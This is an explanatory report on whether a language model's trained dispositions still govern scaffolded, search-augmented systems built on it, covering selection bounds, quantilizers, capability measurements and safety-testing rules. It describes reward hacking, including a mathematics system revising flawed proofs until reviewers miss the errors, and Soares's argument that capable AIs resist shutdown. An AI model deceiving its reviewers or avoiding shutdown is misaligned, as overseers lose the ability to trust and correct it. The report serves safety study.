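# Whether a model's trained dispositions govern the search-augmented and scaffolded systems built on it

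## What is a scaffolded AI system, and why might it escape its model's training?

A scaffolded AI system consists of a trained language model and the software around it, which writes the model's prompts, runs tools on its behalf, stores its notes and chooses among its answers. Most of what companies sell as "AI agents" has this form. Developers shape the model's behaviour by training it, and they do much of their safety testing on the answers it gives by itself. But the whole system can do things the model cannot do alone, and researchers disagree about whether the model's trained habits still govern what the system does.

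### How a model gets its dispositions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Because the picks are random, the same question can get different answers.

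In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting network continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing to. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers. They also score answers it produces itself and adjust the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can come from people who compare answers, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict what those people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often mark an answer right or wrong. A comment under *Advanced intro to AI alignment*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, describes a newer variant in which a model grades answers against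 whatever criteria the developers set, as far as it can judge them. The examples and scores make up the training signal.

A trained disposition is a tendency that a model acquired in training, such as refusing to help with a weapon or reporting a failed test as failed. Its strength depends on how often the model acts that way, so a model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests has a strong disposition to refuse, even though it complies with one. Researchers call a model aligned when its dispositions and goals fit what people want from it. A model's capabilities are what it is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it done.

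### Adding ability after training

In *AI "Agent" Scaffolds*, Raemon defines a scaffold as structure developers build around a language model so that it can accomplish more complex goals. Raemon adds that the resulting "agents" do not obviously have goals of their own. Some writers call the scaffold a harness.

Suppose a firm has an assistant draft 1,000 business plans, and a program estimates the profit of each and keeps the most profitable. The assistant's weights do not change, yet the plan that comes out should be a good deal more lucrative than a typical draft. The firm could add ability in five ways, and it has already used one of them:

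- In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Here n is 1,000.
- In tree search, the program works step by step. It asks for several opening strategies, scores them, asks for several continuations of the promising ones, and carries on down the branching tree. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, joined a trained network to a search of this kind.
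- With tool use, the model's output can include a request, for instance to look up a competitor's prices or run a spreadsheet. The scaffold carries out the request and puts the result into the next prompt.
- Orchestration divides the work among several instances of the model. One studies the market, another does the accounts, and a third assembles their messages into a plan.
- Elicitation means getting more of the model's existing ability out of it, without retraining it from scratch. Better instructions, worked examples and more room for reasoning all count, and the word often takes in tools and scaffolds too.

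Techniques of this sort are important to current progress in AI. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with more than 100 experts. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that review, reports that improvements come increasingly from "post-training" work. Post-training includes refining a model for particular tasks, which adds its own training signal, so the finding does not measure what scaffolds add.

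In this report, "component model" means the network inside such a system. "Base model" would be misleading because in machine learning it usually means a network fresh from pretraining, before the assistant training that instils refusals and honesty, which are the dispositions in dispute. A "composite system" is the component model, or several copies of it, together with the scaffold and any search or selection on top.

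An outer loop is a process outside the model that generates, scores and keeps or discards the model's outputs, prompts or code. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. In the firm's case it is the profit estimate, but it could also be a test, a reward model or the component model itself. Selection pressure is how strongly the loop favours some outputs over the model's usual ones. Researchers measure it by the number of candidates per choice or by the base-2 logarithm of that number, so 1,000 candidates come to about 10 bits. Reward hacking is scoring well with the evaluator while failing at what the evaluator was meant to measure, as when the winning plan scores well only because it exploits a mistake in the profit formula.

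A composite system may behave as if it had a goal that nobody gave to any of its parts. Its effective objective is the goal that best predicts what it does. For the firm's system, this might be simply "a high number from the profit formula", or it might be "honest plans that make money", which would mean that the assistant's training still strongly influences the system's behavior.

### The case that training loses its hold

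The worry about composite systems goes in four steps.

1. Training scores the model's own outputs.
2. A composite system gets part of its ability from outside the model.
3. So it can reach results that training never scored.
4. So nothing in training ensures that the model's values steer those results.

The reasoning adapts an argument about a single AI from Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that some team will eventually have an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expects its alignment to prove shallow at the same moment, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

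Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they pass on, by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about fitness directly, they did not start to pursue it, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that many training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because those lessons rest on one simple logical structure, so training tends to converge on ability. That ability could serve many different goals, and no comparable force pushes an AI towards the goal its developers intended. He also argues that growing ability breaks alignment that seemed to be in place, since an AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown, even if it was trained to allow it.

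*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives a more concrete version of this argument. Suppose flawed data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. When the model uses this belief, its code fails or its simulated bridge behaves wrongly, and a capable model tracks down the error. Now suppose flawed data teaches a model to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. No similar failure exposes the flaw, and if the model revises its desires at all, it does so based on the desires it already has. The profit program in the firm's loop has a similar limitation, since it will weed out plans with bad arithmetic but can't detect plans that mislead customers.

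Soares's argument contains the ideas behind steps 3 and 4, that an AI's abilities can extend beyond its training and that its values need not follow. Step 1 describes ordinary practice. Step 2 extends the argument to scaffolds, which Soares does not discuss; the AI he describes gains new abilities by generalizing. A commenter on his post made this extension, saying that a language model can write knowledge, strategies and code into its context or a database. According to the commenter, the outcome is much like a change of values inside the network, except that it takes place in the model's "extended cognition".

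The extension makes weaker assumptions than the original argument. A loop and a spreadsheet are enough to reach results that training never scored, so the AI doesn't have to master bioengineering. The conclusion is also weaker, because step 4 is only that an assurance is missing, whereas Soares predicts failure. Step 3 is weak on its own, since every new question from a user leads to an answer that training never scored. Developers train models in the hope that their dispositions will hold up in such cases, and they often do. Step 1 is also less true than it used to be, because developers now do much of their training in long tasks that give the model considerable freedom. Where those tasks include tools, the training signal also covers part of the scaffold, though it still doesn't cover a customer's decision to generate 1,000 drafts and keep one.

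For the argument to work, ability from outside must strain a disposition more than an unfamiliar question does, and selection is one reason it might. Suppose training has made the assistant honest enough that only one draft in 500 hides a fee from the customer, but a plan with a hidden fee always makes more profit than the honest plans. A person who asks for a single plan gets a dishonest one 0.2% of the time. The firm picks the most profitable of 1,000 drafts, so it gets a dishonest plan whenever at least one draft hides a fee. If the drafts are independent, the chance of that is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%, even though the component model and its disposition are the same in both cases.

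### The case that the model's dispositions come along

The reply is that the trained model still wrote every word of the winning plan, since the profit program only chooses among drafts. The scaffold looks up a competitor's prices only when the model requests them, and in a team of instances each message comes from a copy with the same training. The trained disposition therefore affects every step. If the assistant hid a fee only once in a million drafts, the firm's chance of ending up with such a plan would fall from 86% to about 0.1%. On this view, the way to counter selection is to train a stronger disposition.

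Long tasks can make a trained disposition more effective. If a harmful project needs 20 steps and the model has a 10% chance of refusing each one, the chance of completing all 20 without a refusal is only 0.9^20, or about 12%. This assumes that each step looks objectionable by itself and that the scaffold does not retry after a refusal. If it does retry, the calculation becomes the earlier one about 1,000 drafts. A similar issue divides the two sides of the debate on amplification, the proposal to build a strong and trustworthy system from many calls to a weaker one.

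*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* adds that coordinating the parts of a system may require a model that can take in a great deal of context, and that such models are more likely to be aligned. Any unaligned part would then tend to work under the direction of an aligned model. In *Scaffolded LLMs*, Stephen Fowler grants that it is an obvious gain for safety that these systems pass information between their parts in natural language, which people can read. But Fowler cautions that text that looks clear may be hard to interpret accurately, even when nothing is pushing the system to obscure it.

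All this assumes that a model's dispositions hold in the unfamiliar situations a scaffold creates. The best-known case for expecting this is Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), which reverses Soares's slogan. Millidge does not discuss scaffolds either, nor does he make the point that every step comes from the model. He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's understanding of what people value should extend further than its ability to act. Reward models work even though they are often tiny, sometimes a single layer on top of the main network. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and mostly do fine, whereas acting well under uncertainty requires exploration of just the right kind. Young children know what they want long before they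 can get it. Language models also learn a fairly robust understanding of human values from ordinary text, in which people discuss values all the time.

These are good reasons to think that a capable model will recognise a dishonest business plan, but weaker reasons to think it will refrain from writing one. Soares had anticipated the point in a footnote. He thinks it is no comfort that language models do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions, since understanding a goal differs from being moved by it. Millidge's argument also leaves open which part of the composite system makes the judgement. In the firm's loop, the assistant writes the plans and the firm chooses among them by formula, so the model's sense of good and bad plays no part in the final choice. It would play a part if the firm had the assistant review the winning plan and veto it. Even then, Millidge concedes that a reward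 model may have weak points, and that a policy optimizing directly against it without restraint could find them. This concession matters more for scaffolds than for single models. Drawing 1,000 drafts and keeping the one the reward model scores highest is a mild form of such optimization.

Some evidence suggests that trained behaviour can fade in settings unlike the training material. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on an attempt to shape a model by training it on documents depicting aligned or misaligned behaviour. The two versions behaved differently on tests close to the training material, but about the same on tests further from it, including more realistic ones in which the model chatted or acted as an agent. OpenAI presents this as an early negative result about one model and one method, and hopes that other varieties of this training will do better.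 The result undercuts the assumption that a disposition visible in one setting will be present at every step of another.

### Who closes the loop

*"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) reviews both sides and traces part of their disagreement to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI. Byrnes thinks the optimists are right that people can pass on preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet. For example, he does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one.

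Byrnes's doubt concerns what happens over time. He argues that open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting those that work, and building on them in the next round. Humans have done this for 100,000 years with much the same brains, and have ended up in situations that no designer of their drives could have foreseen. An AI that ran the whole cycle by itself would likewise keep changing its own circumstances, giving it new options and concepts for which its training had not prepared it. In 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not do this to any significant degree, because people still did most of the selecting and building. He expects that to change, and is mostly pessimistic about the outcome.

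Byrnes is writing about future learning algorithms that select using a flexible sense of coherence, which a profit formula lacks. But a scaffold can supply a crude form of the cycle around a model whose weights never change. If a manager reads the shortlist and throws out the plan with the hidden fee, a person is selecting, and the optimists' picture is roughly right. If the program pastes each winning plan into the next prompt as an example to improve on, and nobody looks until the fiftieth round, the assistant still writes every word, but it is imitating the plans that have scored well on the profit formula so far.

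## How much capability can be added after training, and what do earlier safety tests still show?

The second step of the worry is that a composite system gets part of its ability from outside the model, and researchers can measure this. An early attempt, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), collects published results on "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It sorts the techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (which includes best-of-n sampling) and data (more or better material for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller scale).

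### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may be very different improvements. To compare gains across tests, Davidson and colleagues converted each one into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C' to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C'/C.

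One of their examples uses mathematical word problems. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote 100 solutions to each problem. A verifier, which is a copy of the model fine-tuned to estimate whether a solution is correct, picked the one to submit. This system outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without a verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore more than 26. Fine-tuning the verifier used about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before because the system wrote and rated 100 solutions.

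Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, they ran no experiments of their own, so they had to rely on the models compared in the original papers. Some of the large models had received too little training for their size, which made the enhancements look better than they were. When they repeated the calculation with newer models, the gains from step-by-step reasoning were smaller. Researchers may also prefer to publish results on the tests where their technique does best. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single estimate and more in the general picture.

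The survey is also hard to use as evidence for step 2 because many of the enhancements change the model's weights. One of the largest gains, more than 3,900 at following instructions, belongs to InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and comparisons. That kind of training gives an assistant its dispositions, so InstructGPT is a poor example of ability that comes from outside the model.

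Some techniques that leave the weights unchanged still produce large gains. Showing the model solved examples produced a gain of more than 26 on one collection of language tests, though only about 2 on some others. LATS, an agent that uses tree search, enabled GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 on a programming test, a gain of more than 10, but used about 80 times the compute per answer. A coding model with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, which corresponds to a gain of more than 100.

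The measure can't be applied when a scaffold makes a new kind of task possible. A language model without a scaffold can't browse the web or operate a laboratory robot, however much compute went into training it, so there is no C' to put in the formula. These cases would support step 2 most strongly.

### What scaffolds add to current models

More recent work often runs the same model in different scaffolds and compares the scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next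 and condenses the history when it gets long.

The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the highest setting, the comparison is 62.7% against 98.6%, and the better result cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. At the low setting, the comparison is 17.5% against 98.0%.

Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. By that reckoning, the new model added about 55 points and the harness another 36.

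Still, the harness probably did not give Astra an ability it lacked. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its products, so the new harness brought the test closer to the conditions of training. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra also support its explanation.

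ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

A stronger case for step 2 comes from mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind system in which some agents divide a problem into parallel tasks, others write code, search the literature and attempt proofs, and reviewer agents check the drafts. Many of the agents run on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system set a record at the time by solving 23 of 48 problems (48%) in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 19%. Epoch AI,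 the research organisation that runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but missed two that others had.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing up the work. Epoch's usual harness includes a Python interpreter and limits tokens, whereas the co-mathematician used its own tools with no token limit and had up to 48 hours per problem. Some of the 29 points could come from the larger budget.

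The developers' own tests show more clearly what the tools contributed. In a problem about geometric tilings, the system reduced the core of the question to a list of yes-or-no conditions and used a standard program to search for a way to satisfy them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with less scope to develop code, attempted a much harder, purely theoretical solution. In another problem, literature search supplied the exact statements of theorems that the models otherwise recalled only in a more general form.

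*AI co-mathematician* also reports that when an agent can't repair a flawed proof but still has to satisfy the reviewers, the system sometimes revises the argument over several rounds until it is still wrong but the reviewers can no longer detect the errors. The developers call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and consider it relatively rare. It is a form of reward hacking that needs no change to the model's weights, since the loop keeps whatever passes review and so makes passing review part of the system's effective objective.

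### When a better scaffold adds little

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has several copies of the model propose and rate actions before each step. Sceptics suspected that these scaffolds understate what models can do, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised programming scaffolds.

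The specialised scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, were not clearly better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR resampled its results to gauge the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the estimate of its performance. METR's versions of the two products were somewhat rough, and both products are designed mainly for working alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, although there was no user.

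All four scaffolds let the model act repeatedly and see the results, and a model without such a loop could not attempt most of these tasks. METR's result is therefore consistent with scaffolding itself adding a lot of capability. It suggests that further engineering may add little once a competent loop is in place, at least on tasks like these.

Other comparisons found larger differences. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder questions. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable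 models would depend less on their scaffolds.

The 28-point gap should be treated with some caution. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. Sometimes one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the price. After allowing for price and for differences between benchmarks, they found that scaffold choice explained more of the variation in scores than model choice. But a change of scaffold that helped some models made others worse. They describe the work as a first pass, and a Claude model did the data analysis under their guidance.

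On one benchmark, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude inside that scaffold and adapt the two to each other, though they can't establish this from their data. If they are right, some of the ability that appears to come from the scaffold is in the weights, and training has covered the model's behaviour in that scaffold.

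### Revealing an ability and adding one

A scaffold can let a model use an ability it already has, or it can supply something the model lacks. The cases so far differ in this respect:

| Change | What it supplies | Where the ability lies |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves (ARC Prize) | Memory of a kind the model has in training | Mostly in the model |
| Letting Astra write and run code (ARC Prize) | Exact execution of programs the model wrote | Partly in each |
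| A solver for yes-or-no conditions (*AI co-mathematician*) | A long search that the model can't do reliably in text | Mostly in the composite |
| A verifier that picks one of 100 solutions (Davidson and colleagues) | Reliability | Correct answers in the model, reliability in the composite |

Selection is the hardest to classify. The model wrote the winning solution, so in one sense it could already solve the problem. But suppose it gets a certain kind of problem right only 5% of the time. If its attempts are independent and the verifier never errs, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Users would then find the composite excellent at problems that the model alone usually gets wrong.

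The difference matters because step 2 is supposed to lead to results that training never scored. If a scaffold only restores the model's memory, the developer can do the same in training and testing, so the model's dispositions can form around the ability. A solver for yes-or-no conditions is different unless the training tasks included one. The model can still decline to use the solver for a harmful purpose, so its dispositions keep some influence. But when it does use the solver, it acts on results that it did not produce and may not be able to check.

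Step 2 therefore seems true, though the most impressive numbers overstate it. InstructGPT's gain came from training, and much of Astra's probably came from removing a handicap. A system can also become more capable without behaving differently. Starace cites a large comparison in which scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

### What a safety test examined

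A pre-release test evaluates a model with a particular scaffold, set of tools and budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless the testers explain how they elicited those capabilities. The audit credits METR with showing in 2024 that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

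If testers get a model to carry out a cyberattack, the model has that ability, and no later scaffold will make that finding false. A failed attempt shows only that the model could not do it with the help the testers gave it, so Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

The same reasoning doesn't work for dispositions, because a new scaffold could make bad behaviour either more or less common. A test could correctly find that the assistant in the business-plan example rarely hides a fee, and still be a very poor guide to the firm's final plan.

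Users can also add a lot of capability for little money. Davidson and colleagues report that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% of the original training. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Regulators who monitor only large training runs would miss such improvements, so Davidson and colleagues argue that governance should also cover enhancements and deployment.

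Reasoning models make spending after training more important, since a user can often get better results by paying for more computation per answer. How much the results improve depends partly on the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned, but with the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter would therefore have seen little benefit from a larger budget.

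### Safety margins and re-testing

One remedy is a safety buffer, in which a developer introduces protective measures before tests show the level of capability it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold was met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore trigger the precautions while still failing most of the time, which left some room for later users to make it more reliable.

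It is hard to know how large a buffer should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 25% for how it accounts for post-training enhancements. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" and says the company may test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. The reviewers wanted to know which enhancements the company had considered and what forecasts it had made.

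When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, it extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months. It judged that further development would pose low risk from the threats it had studied if the trend held, but it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. The assessment also relied partly on what OpenAI told METR about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities.

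In the European Union, the main text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives developers one optional way to comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to begin enforcing them a year later.

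The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks and expressly excludes AI systems, but signatories recognise that they should take account of foreseeable system architectures, other software that may integrate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's appendix on testing as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to both the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Examples of such elicitation include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and additional computation per answer.

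The Code also requires signatories to keep testing their models, with lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a change in the computation available per answer or in what the model can access. They must do a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and again under conditions that the Code specifies. At least every 12 months, they must also review their whole safety framework, considering how people are likely to use the models over the following year. METR (2025) drew partly on the Code to draft an example framework for a hypothetical developer, which combines such trigger points with state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

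These rules are most useful for changes that a developer can foresee or observe. Suppose the firm with the business plans used to take the assistant's first draft and now keeps the most profitable of 1,000. The assistant's capabilities and propensities are the same as when it was safety-tested. The Code could still apply, because one reason to review a framework early is that safety measures have become materially less effective. But the developer would first have to find out about the change. It may notice 1,000 similar requests if the assistant runs on its servers, but the profit formula that chooses among the answers is on the firm's computers.

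## How far can picking the best of many samples move a system from its model's habits?

Even without seeing the profit formula, the assistant's developer can work out how much harm selection could do. The formula chooses among plans that the component model writes anyway, so there is a limit to how common any kind of plan can become. That limit depends only on how often the model writes such plans and how many drafts the firm requests.

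### A ceiling on rare behaviour

Suppose the model produces a certain kind of answer, say an illegal business plan, with probability p. One draft avoids it with probability 1 − p. Each draft is a fresh random draw from the same prompt, so all n drafts avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. Best-of-n can't return an illegal plan unless at least one draft is illegal, which gives

P(best-of-n returns an illegal plan) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n·p.

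The second inequality holds because each extra draft adds at most p to the chance that an illegal plan turns up.

If p is one in a million, the ceiling for 1,000 drafts is 0.1%, as in the earlier case of the hidden fee. With a million drafts, the ceiling rises to 63%, while n·p reaches 100% and no longer sets a limit.

| How often the model alone does it | 10 drafts | 1,000 drafts | 1,000,000 drafts |
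|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

The system reaches the ceiling only if the evaluator ranks illegal plans above all others. If the estimated profit is unrelated to legality, the rate stays at p. If the evaluator ranks illegal plans below all others, best-of-n returns one only when every draft is illegal, which has probability p^n. With two drafts, a fault that appears in one draft in 500 would then get through once in 250,000 times. Selection can therefore strengthen a trained disposition as well as weaken it.

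The bound gives some support to the view that developers can counter selection by training stronger dispositions. To keep the same ceiling, they would have to reduce p tenfold for each tenfold increase in the number of drafts.

### Measuring the whole shift

The ceiling applies to one kind of answer at a time. Researchers measure the overall change in a system's answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the composite system gives, they calculate how many times likelier the system was to give it than the model alone, then take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the system's answers. It is zero if the system gives each answer with the same probability as the model.

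The ranking of the answers is enough to calculate how far best-of-n moves a system from its model's habits. Each answer's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. A single draft's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so its probability density is 1 throughout. The best of n drafts has a rank of at most u only if all n drafts do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the best draft's rank, n·u^(n−1).

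This density is also the ratio the definition asks for, since the ordinary density is 1. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. Averaged over the winners, log u comes to −1/n, as integration by parts shows. The KL divergence is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For 1,000 drafts, this is about 5.9 using natural logarithms, or 8.5 bits. That is a little less than the 10 bits of selection pressure because the winner usually falls slightly short of the top rank.

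*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula, which many papers gave as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the evaluator prefers 1. Best-of-n then returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^n. Selection can at most double that answer's original probability of one half, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

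The derivation went wrong by treating the ranks as continuous, which would mean that no answer could come up twice. The error is small when the most likely answer has a probability far below 1/n². The formula should be nearly exact for the firm, because two identical business plans are very unlikely, but it can give far too high a value for yes-or-no questions.

A KL figure is a much weaker guarantee against rare harm than the n·p bound. Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that the system has kept the model's abilities, and KL divergence is an average, which is reasonable for that purpose. But a system with the same divergence as best-of-1,000 could still give an answer about 48% of the time that the model gives one time in a million, if nearly all of the shift went into that one kind of answer. Best-of-1,000 can't do this because it makes no answer more than 1,000 times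 as likely.

### Picking a good answer instead of the best

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, also limits how much likelier any action can become. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's guarantee that picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of acting straight from the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

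*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the bound behind this. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution to choose any given action. If no action has a negative cost, the expected cost can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/q. It reaches that limit when all the costly actions are in the top fraction q. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because the winning draft can't cost more than all n drafts together. Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

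The guarantee's usefulness depends on the trusted distribution. If a firm uses the component model's own answers, the guarantee limits expected harm to at most 100 times the model's usual level, which is little help if that level is unknown or already serious. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

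Carey identifies another weakness, which is that the useful guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy (the score the system optimizes) can underestimate an action's true value. Without that limit, demonstrations can look acceptable on average because a few excellent actions make up for some terrible ones. If the proxy scores the excellent actions too low, the quantilizer may discard them and keep the terrible ones.

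Carey also tested quantilizers in three games where maximizing the proxy leads to strange behaviour. One agent, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of hopping. Another, playing pinball, trapped the ball between two bumpers where it would score indefinitely. In the third game, a car parked on a hill to the right instead of driving to the finish.

The quantilizers got better true results than the maximizing agents in all three games, but in pinball and the car game they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human demonstrations. They substantially outperformed imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 1%. Pinball was the one game where the theoretical guarantee applied, so the theory did not predict well where quantilization would help.

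### Choosing at every step

The ceiling of n applies when the evaluator compares complete answers. A scaffold that selects after each step can shift the outcome much further with the same number of samples.

Suppose a plan has six steps. At each step the model proposes 10 versions, and the evaluator keeps one. Selection can make a particular version up to 10 times more likely at each step. These factors multiply, so a complete plan can become up to a million times more likely, although the model has written only 60 short samples. Best-of-n would need a million complete plans to allow the same increase.

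The full factor of a million arises only when the favoured version is rare at every step, but the increase is still large in less extreme cases. Suppose an illegal plan requires a particular choice at each of the six steps, and the model makes each choice 10% of the time. Alone, the model writes the whole plan once in a million attempts. If the evaluator sees 10 samples at each step and picks the bad choice whenever it appears, the chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and the chance of all six is 0.65^6, or about 7.6%. Picking the best of 10 complete drafts, which contain about as much text as the 60 samples, would produce the illegal plan at most 0.001% of the time.

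For this to happen, the evaluator has to favour the bad choice at every step, before the plan is complete. A profit formula that works only on finished plans can't do that, but a reward model that scores partial plans might, if it has learned that each of the six choices tends to come before high profits.

Selecting in stages also saves samples in ordinary use. Beirami and colleagues cite a method that generates text in blocks, picking the best of several candidates for each block before continuing. It generally achieves a trade-off between reward and KL divergence similar to that of picking among whole responses, with about a tenth as many samples per choice.

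The multiplication also applies to quantilizers. One that picks from the top 10% at each of six steps can make a sequence a million times more likely, which suggests one reason to be cautious when a quantilizer acts repeatedly.

### The winner's curse

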